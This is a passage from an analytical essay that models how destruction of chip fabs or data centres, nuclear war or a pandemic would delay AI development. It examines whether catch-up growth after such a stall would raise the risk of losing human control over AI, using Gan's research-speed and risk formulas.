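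*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that effective compute has grown roughly tenfold a year. At that pace, a developer that lost 90% of its compute would need about a year to make up the loss. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* similarly estimates that a tenfold advantage in compute amounts to a lead of one to two years.

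Growth could be much faster once AI does all the research. The median guess in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* is a gain of about a million-fold in the first year after an AI company fully automates its research, if the company goes as fast as it can. At a steady rate, each tenfold gain would take two months. But a developer that had lost 90% of its chips could not expect to go that fast, because its AI researchers would need those chips to run.

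The ceiling on the delay depends on a very speculative forecast of how much AI will speed up research. If AI never speeds up research as much as forecast, a late attack could cause a longer delay.

Forecasts of when this will happen also change quickly. In early 2026, two forecasters at the AI Futures Project brought forward their predictions for one milestone by more than a year, three months after publishing them. At this milestone, a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The sooner such milestones arrive, the more of the necessary chips already exist, and the less a developer would lose if the fabs were destroyed.

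### One developer with everyone's chips

A government whose AI industry was under attack could seize the surviving chips. In the strike model, it gives 90% of them to the country's leading developer, along with 90% of all later ones. The developer stops serving customers, who had been using 37% of its compute, and spends everything on research and training. Its gain is:

research compute after / before = (0.9 × share of chips surviving) / (0.63 × developer's old share)

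Suppose the developer had 20 of its country's 100 units and so used 12.6 for research. If a war destroys the fabs but no data centres, the developer now has 90 units for research, about seven times as many. It will have more for research than before the war unless the war destroys more than 86% of the country's chips. The 20% share is invented, but with a share of 40% the break-even point is still 72%.

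Without the war, the developer's compute would have taken about two years to grow from 12.6 units to 90, so for those two years it has more compute than it would have had in peacetime. If the war also destroys half the data centres, the advantage lasts about 16 months.

The modellers found the same effect. When only the fabs were lost, concentration could leave the leading developer with more compute than it would otherwise have had. When data centres were lost too, concentration nearly cancelled the delay. The modellers warn that China might blockade Taiwan to slow American AI, but instead frighten the US government into creating a stronger project.

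This could cause a restart jump without stored-up algorithms, saved weights or rebuilt fabs. Training with seven times the compute would add about 0.33 points of capability, or seven months of progress at the recent pace, according to the formula that Ho and colleagues fitted. The jump could come very soon after the war, because the leading developer might hardly have to stop work.

Seized chips would be hard to combine in one training run because they would be of different types and in different buildings. But a government might not need to combine them all. According to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025), the largest data centre in December 2025 could have repeated GPT-4's training about 70 times in the roughly three months the original took. If one such site survived, the developer could train its largest model there and use the scattered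 chips for experiments.

In *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline*, a fictional scenario, the destruction of TSMC leaves the leading American company with the world's largest cluster. The company can train a model up to about ten times as large as its existing ones, but before it can scale up further it has to wait for new fabs, which take more than four years to build even in the most optimistic projections.

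### A cruder estimate for Taiwan

The online post *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* makes a simpler calculation about one American and one Chinese company, both taken from *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario of very fast AI progress.

The American company starts in May 2025 with enough compute for 6.4 × 10^26 operations a month, and its compute grows 3.4-fold a year. An invasion of Taiwan then limits each country's supply of new chips to those it can make itself. The supply to American companies falls to between a twelfth and an eighteenth of its former level. The US government may respond by giving the leading company its rivals' chips, which multiplies its compute by 2.5.

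The table shows how many months after May 2025 the American company reaches each of two totals, assuming an invasion in November 2026 and the larger of the two supply cuts. The post gives the 33- and 41-month figures, and the others follow from its growth rates.

| Total operations since May 2025 | No invasion | Invasion, companies merged | Invasion, no merger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^29 | 28 months | 25 months | 33 months |
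| 3 × 10^29 | 39 months | 41 months | 58 months |

With a merger, the company reaches the first total 3 months earlier than in peacetime. It reaches the second 2 months late, because by then the loss of new chips outweighs the gain from the seized ones. Without a merger, it reaches the first total 5 months late and the second 19 months late.

The calculation ignores chip failures and assumes that American production grows 3.4-fold a year from its low post-invasion level. It also assumes that the Chinese company's compute keeps growing fivefold a year, unaffected by the loss of supplies from Taiwan. The strike model is more realistic here because it accounts for the expected loss of China's smuggled chips when TSMC stops producing.

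The post also includes a version in which progress depends on the square root of compute, on the grounds that better methods have supplied about half of past progress. In that version, the merger speeds up the company's progress only about 1.6-fold. The invasion dates the post considered, March and November 2026, have both passed. Still, the pattern in the table fits the strike model's, in that concentration can mask the effect of losing the fabs for a year or two but not for longer.

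### What a nuclear war or a pandemic would change

In the strike model, governments keep racing despite the damage and spend whatever it takes to stay on their original schedule. The modellers admit that private investors and insurers would avoid data centres that an enemy might destroy, and that governments might not make up the lost investment. PitchBook's *Iran War Raises New Risks for AI Datacenters* (2026) cites an average construction cost of about $10.7 million per megawatt in 2025. At that price, replacing one gigawatt of data centres would cost almost $11 billion, excluding chips.

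The delay from losing data centres is small only if buyers keep up this spending. If they ordered half as many new chips after a war destroyed 90 of 100 units, developers would reach 260 units ten to eleven months late instead of four.

Governments might not want to race, either. Séan Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), concludes that American commentators have largely constructed the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. But the paper adds that China may feel compelled to race if that story takes hold, and an attack on its data centres would presumably have the same effect. A pandemic would give countries no such reason to race unless one blamed another for causing it.

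The strike model also assumes that the electricity supply survives. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* warns that a single training run could soon need up to a gigawatt, enough for a city. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the United States was already struggling to add power stations fast enough for its AI industry. After a nuclear war, homes and hospitals would need electricity first. Investors would also hesitate to build data centres where they could not be sure of a grid connection. Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that starting a year late would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life.

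A long power failure would lengthen the stall but leave more hardware for a quick restart than the strike model allows for.

Another gap in the strike model is that it removes chips but not researchers. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) points out that a war could kill thousands of AI experts in the cities where they live, which would plausibly set progress back by years. The model also assumes that better methods help equally at any scale, but Gundlach and colleagues found that the most valuable ones help less in smaller training runs. Both simplifications make the estimated delays too short.

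Nearly every assumption in the model could fail in a nuclear war, and nearly all of the failures would lengthen the delay. Broken power lines and missing spare parts would keep surviving chips out of use, with much the same effect as continuing destruction. Concentrating the surviving chips would also help less, since a government might be unable to find them, let alone power them. A delay of one to five years therefore looks more like a minimum for a nuclear war than a central estimate. The strikes in the model could start such a war, since both countries have nuclear weapons.

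A pandemic destroys no chips, so the strike model would give a delay of zero, and all of the actual delay would come from factors the model omits. But a government could still give the idle chips to one developer. Because every data centre would be intact, that developer could get the full sevenfold gain from the earlier example if it had enough healthy staff to use the chips.

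## Growth models: how fast research would go after a stall

The strike model estimates how late developers would reach a milestone. To distinguish a slow recovery from catch-up growth, we also need to know how fast they would progress once work resumed. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, gives a formula for this in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). Gan studied deliberate pauses in which new chips keep arriving, but compute is a separate term in the formula, so it is easy to see what changes if a war destroys the chips instead.

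### Gan's formula

research speed = productivity of the best model × (compute used for research)^(1/2)

Research speed is how much capability rises each month. Gan measures capability on a scale from 0, where AI can do all of software engineering, to 1, where AI beats top human experts at nearly every mental task. AI models do much of the research between these two points, so better models speed it up. With the same chips, research at level 1 goes ten times as fast as at level 0.

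The exponent of 1/2 means that compute has diminishing returns. A developer needs four times as many chips to go twice as fast.

In Gan's main scenario, a developer uses half its compute for this research, its compute doubles every six months, and it goes from 0 to 1 on the scale in 18 months. Compute grows eightfold in that time, which makes research 2.8 times as fast. Better models multiply this by ten, so research is 28 times as fast at the end as at the start. The developer takes about 15 months to cover the first half of the scale and about three to cover the second.

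Gan took the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and chose the exponent for illustration, so the scenario is more reliable for directions and rough ratios than for dates.

### Why a paused developer speeds up

Suppose the developer pauses for 12 months at level 0 while its compute keeps growing. Gan's formula gives its later progress in four steps.

1. Getting from one level to another takes a fixed amount of research capacity, which is the square root of research compute added up over time. The amount depends on the two levels but not on the date.
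2. Compute doubles every six months, so its square root doubles every 12. By month t, a developer that never paused has accumulated capacity in proportion to 2^(t/12) − 1.
3. The paused developer accumulates nothing until month 12. After that, its total is proportional to 2^(t/12) − 2.
4. Both developers need the same total to reach a given level. Setting the two expressions equal gives:

2^(new date/12) = 2^(old date/12) + 1

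A level the developer would have reached in month 12 now arrives in month 19, because 2^(19/12) is about 3. The delay shrinks from 12 months to seven.

| Capability level | Month reached without a pause | Month reached with a pause | Delay in months | Speed at this level, compared with no pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12 (restart) | 12 | 2.00 times |
| 0.10 | 6 | 15.3 | 9 | 1.71 times |
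| 0.29 | 12 | 19.0 | 7 | 1.50 times |
| 0.50 | 15.1 | 21.1 | 6 | 1.42 times |
| 1.00 | 18 | 23.2 | 5 | 1.35 times |

The developer restarts with four times its old compute, so it progresses twice as fast as it would have at the same level. This catch-up growth fades. The developer never fully catches up because the extra 1 in the equation never disappears, though it matters less as the other numbers grow.

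Longer pauses shorten the transition much more. After a one-year pause, the developer gets from 0 to 1 in about 11 months instead of 18. After a two-year pause it takes six and a half months, and after a three-year pause only three and a half. A government that had planned for an 18-month transition would have very little time to react, which is what opponents of a pause fear. Even so, the developer reaches level 1 later than it would have without the pause. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a companion paper by Gan, a leading country reaches level 1 in month 39.6 after a three-year pause, almost 22 months late.

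The companion paper also shows how growing compute helps a rival that starts six months behind. If the rival secretly resumes work on the first day of a joint pause, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it waits a year before cheating, it needs 8.6 months, and if it waits two years, it needs 5.7 months.

The formula produces no jump at restart, because idle chips raise the speed of research but not the level from which it resumes. Real developers can put their chips into one very large training run and release the result all at once, so their progress would be less smooth than Gan's curve.

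Developers could also choose not to speed up. Gan points out that after a year's pause, the developer could follow its old schedule, 12 months late, with only 12.5% of its compute instead of 50%. The rest could go to customers or safety research. A developer that had lost 90% of its chips could not do this, because the old schedule would take five times the compute it owned.

### Whether catching up adds danger

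Gan also estimates the risk of a catastrophe, defined as a permanent loss of human control over AI. The model separates the danger of having a powerful AI in use, which builds up every month, from the danger of training a stronger one, which comes with each advance:

danger per month = danger of the current model + danger per step × research speed

Safety research reduces both dangers, but Gan also considers a case in which it achieves nothing. That case fits an involuntary stall fairly well, because safety researchers might be dead or busy with more urgent work.

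In the main scenario, a developer that never pauses has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. This is high. Gan cites one group of forecasters who put the risk of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5–10%. To find how a pause changes the figure, Gan adds up the danger over all the months and converts the total into a probability:

probability = 1 − e^(−total danger)

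Without a pause, the total is 1.386. A 12-month pause at level 0 adds only 0.028, because the first model is the least dangerous. The developer then spends less time at each of the later, more dangerous levels, which removes 0.201. The total falls to 1.213 and the probability falls by 4.7 percentage points to about 70.3%, even though nobody has learned anything about safety.

A later pause is worse because the developer spends it with a more dangerous model. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the risk of catastrophe, and one that begins in month 15 raises it by 7.7 percentage points. By month 15, each month with the current model is about 22 times as dangerous as a month with the first model. In a slower version of the scenario, where the developer needs 36 months without a pause, a pause raises the risk only if it begins after month 30, and an immediate pause lowers the risk by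 only 2.3 percentage points.

The early pause helps only because compute keeps growing. If the developer restarted with the same chips, waiting would still add 0.028 with nothing to offset it, so the probability would rise to about 75.7%.

Losing chips would be worse. Gan models a rule that cuts the share of compute used for capability research from 50% to 7.7%. The developer then takes 30 months to reach level 1, and if safety research achieves nothing, a catastrophe becomes 5.4 percentage points more likely. A war that destroyed about 85% of the developer's research chips would have the same effect in the formula, provided compute then grew at its old rate. But the formula does not account for the fact that a developer with fewer chips could also run fewer copies of its model, which might make the model less dangerous.

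The benefit of an early pause also depends on the assumption that the monthly danger of advancing is proportional to speed. At twice the speed, each month of training new models is twice as dangerous, but each level takes half as long, so the danger per level stays the same.

Gan acknowledges an objection from a 2026 version of a paper by the economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner. An earlier version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, lets the danger depend on speed raised to a power, ζ (zeta). Dividing the monthly danger by speed gives:

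danger of crossing one level ∝ speed^(ζ − 1)

If ζ is 1, speed doesn't change the danger of each level, as in Gan's model. If ζ is 2, a developer that goes twice as fast doubles the danger of each level. This would make sense if developers need time to learn from one system before training the next, as Belrose argues. If ζ is below 1, going faster makes each level safer.

Setting ζ to 2 in Gan's scenario, while keeping the risk without a pause at 75%, makes the early 12-month pause raise the risk to about 77.7% instead of lowering it to 70.3%. The pause leaves the risk unchanged when ζ is about 1.6. Neither Gan nor Trammell and Aschenbrenner estimate ζ for AI, so the 4.7-point reduction in risk is unreliable.

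Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that if a government responds to faster progress by spending more on safety, faster progress may lower the total risk even if ζ is somewhat above 1. Such spending works best on protections that cover many experiments at once. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases costs the same whether one laboratory is doing risky research or ten, but every laboratory needs its own safety equipment. A later version of the paper, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), concludes that the safest rate of technological growth is usually above zero, because some dangerous technologies already exist and progress can help to control them. After a nuclear war or severe pandemic, though, a government might be unable to pay for more safety work when research sped up.

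### What happens when the chips are gone

Gan does not model the destruction of chips, so the figures from here on are only an illustration, made by changing the compute term in Gan's formula.

If compute quadruples during a year's pause, research restarts at twice its old speed. If a war instead destroys 90% of the compute, research restarts at √0.1, or about 0.32, of its old speed. Because of diminishing returns, research loses only about two-thirds of its speed.

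How fast research would go after a stall depends heavily on the exponent. Research would keep 56% of its speed with an exponent of 1/4, but only 10% with an exponent of 1. The true exponent could be closer to 1 if researchers have plenty of ideas and spend most of their time waiting for experiments.

Under the formula, losing model weights would also slow research. If a developer at level 0.5 lost its weights and had to go back to a level 0 model, that model would be about a third as productive at research. This would slow the developer's research as much as losing 90% of its chips, and the developer would also have to repeat its earlier progress.

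The developer that loses 90% of its compute needs a tenfold increase, or 3.3 doublings, to recover it. The table shows how long this takes at three rates of growth. The last column applies Gan's formula to a developer that restarts at level 0.

| Compute doubles every | Time to regain the old compute | Time to get from level 0 to level 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 20 months | 33 months |
| 12 months | 40 months | 47 months |
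| 24 months | 80 months | 62 months |

Without the war, the developer would have needed 18 months. In the slowest case, it reaches level 1 a year and a half before it regains its old compute, because better models speed up the research. That depends on AI being able to do most of the work, so it would not apply if the war came before AI reached level 0.

Gan uses the six-month doubling time for normal growth. Chipmakers could hardly sustain it while rebuilding their fabs, so the other two rows are more realistic if the fabs are lost too.

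### When the first big run would beat the old record

A developer could be doing research slowly and still release a record-breaking model, if it had found better methods since its last big training run. The condition for a restart jump is:

surviving share of compute × gain from better methods > 1

The left side is the effective compute of the first big run after the stall, relative to the old record. If 10% of the compute survives, methods have to become more than ten times as efficient for that run to beat the record. Whether they do depends on how fast they improve during the stall.

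| Yearly gain in efficiency | After one year | After two years | Time to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 0.2 | 0.4 | 40 months |
| Threefold | 0.3 | 0.9 | 25 months |
| Sixfold | 0.6 | 3.6 | 15 months |

The twofold rate is close to what Patel and Han found on a fixed budget, so it seems the best guide to a world with few chips. At that rate, the first big run after a two-year stall would be at less than half the old record.

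Even at the sixfold rate estimated for the best models, the jump would be modest. By the formula that Ho and colleagues fitted, 3.6 times the effective compute is worth about five months of normal progress, much less than the two years of the stall. If the new methods depended on scale as strongly as the transformer does, their advantage would shrink by more than half in a run with a tenth of the compute, from 3.6 times to about 1.5.

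With new chips, the break-even point would come sooner. If compute and efficiency both doubled every year, the first record-breaking run would be possible after 20 months instead of 40.

The surviving share here means the compute available for the largest run. A government that seized the surviving chips for one developer could raise that share, perhaps enough to beat the record without new methods.

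Multiplying these figures by the research speeds from Gan's formula would count the gains from better methods twice, because capability in Gan's model already rises partly through those gains. A 36-fold improvement in efficiency does not make a developer working at 0.32 of its old speed go 36 times faster. The break-even calculation shows whether the first big model after the stall would be better than the last one before it, while Gan's formula shows how quickly further progress would follow.

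### Four kinds of stall

The next table applies both calculations to the four cases, using Gan's normal growth rate, at which compute quadruples every year. Compute and speed are shown relative to their values when work stopped. The speeds are for a developer that still has its staff and its best model.

| Kind of stall | Compute at the restart | Research speed at the restart | Gain in methods needed to beat the old record |
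|---|---|---|---|
| Fabs lost; 9% of chips fail each year for two years | 0.83 | 0.91 | 1.2-fold |
| 90% of data-centre chips lost; fabs deliver on schedule for a year | 3.1 | 1.8 | None |
| Fabs and 90% of chips lost; no replacements yet | 0.1 | 0.32 | Tenfold |
| Pandemic; fabs run at a quarter of planned output for a year | 1.75 | 1.3 | None |

After the loss of the fabs, capabilities could easily jump at restart, but fast growth would be harder to achieve. Researchers who kept working through the pause would need only a 1.2-fold gain in efficiency to produce a jump, and even the twofold rate would provide that in about three months. But because compute would keep shrinking, a developer that restarted at level 0 would need about 37 months to reach level 1, twice as long as without the war.

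When only the data centres are gone, most of the recovery comes from new chips. At Gan's growth rate, the fabs would restore the old amount of compute in less than six months. If the developer could install chips as they arrived and never stopped work, it would get from 0 to 1 in about 20 months instead of 18. This fits the very small delay in the strike model.

A shortage of buildings would slow that recovery but make it more abrupt. If a year's new chips sat in warehouses and then all came into use at once, compute would rise from 0.1 to 3.1 and research would go more than five times as fast. Even without new methods, the first big run could use three times the compute of the old record, a gain equal to about four months of normal progress. In practice, data centres would open one at a time, spreading the gain over many months.

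A jump in capabilities at restart is least likely if both the fabs and the chips are gone. Even if methods improved twofold a year, developers would need more than three years to make up for the missing chips. Growth afterwards would also be slow, because developers would have few chips and could add more only as fast as people rebuilt the fabs.

The pandemic scenario looks like the best case for a fast restart, but Gan's formula has no term for staff. Omitting staff makes some sense in Gan's scenario, where AI can already do all of software engineering, but less if a pandemic strikes while people still choose the experiments, repair the machines and judge the results.

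A simple way to include them is:

research speed = productivity of the best model × (compute × staff)^(1/2)

The equal weight on compute and staff is a guess, and the evidence on how easily one can replace the other is mixed. Under this formula, a developer with four times its old compute and a quarter of its researchers would work at the same speed as before. With the 1.75 units of compute in the table and half of its staff, it would work at 94% of its old speed. The formula also implies that it would make no progress if no researchers came back, however many chips it had.

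Stored models could do some of the missing work, but Gan's productivity term already includes the help researchers get from AI. Counting the models again as extra staff would exaggerate the recovery.

Gan also assumes that compute grows regardless of what the developer does. In a pandemic, that growth would require enough healthy people to run the fabs and power plants.

Whether the staff loss is temporary or permanent therefore matters more than the number of idle machines. If a quarantine kept researchers at home and then ended, they could return within days to more chips than they had before. They could beat the old record without new methods, though 1.75 times the compute is worth only about two months of normal progress. If the disease had killed many of them, the same chips might sit idle until new researchers had learned to use them.
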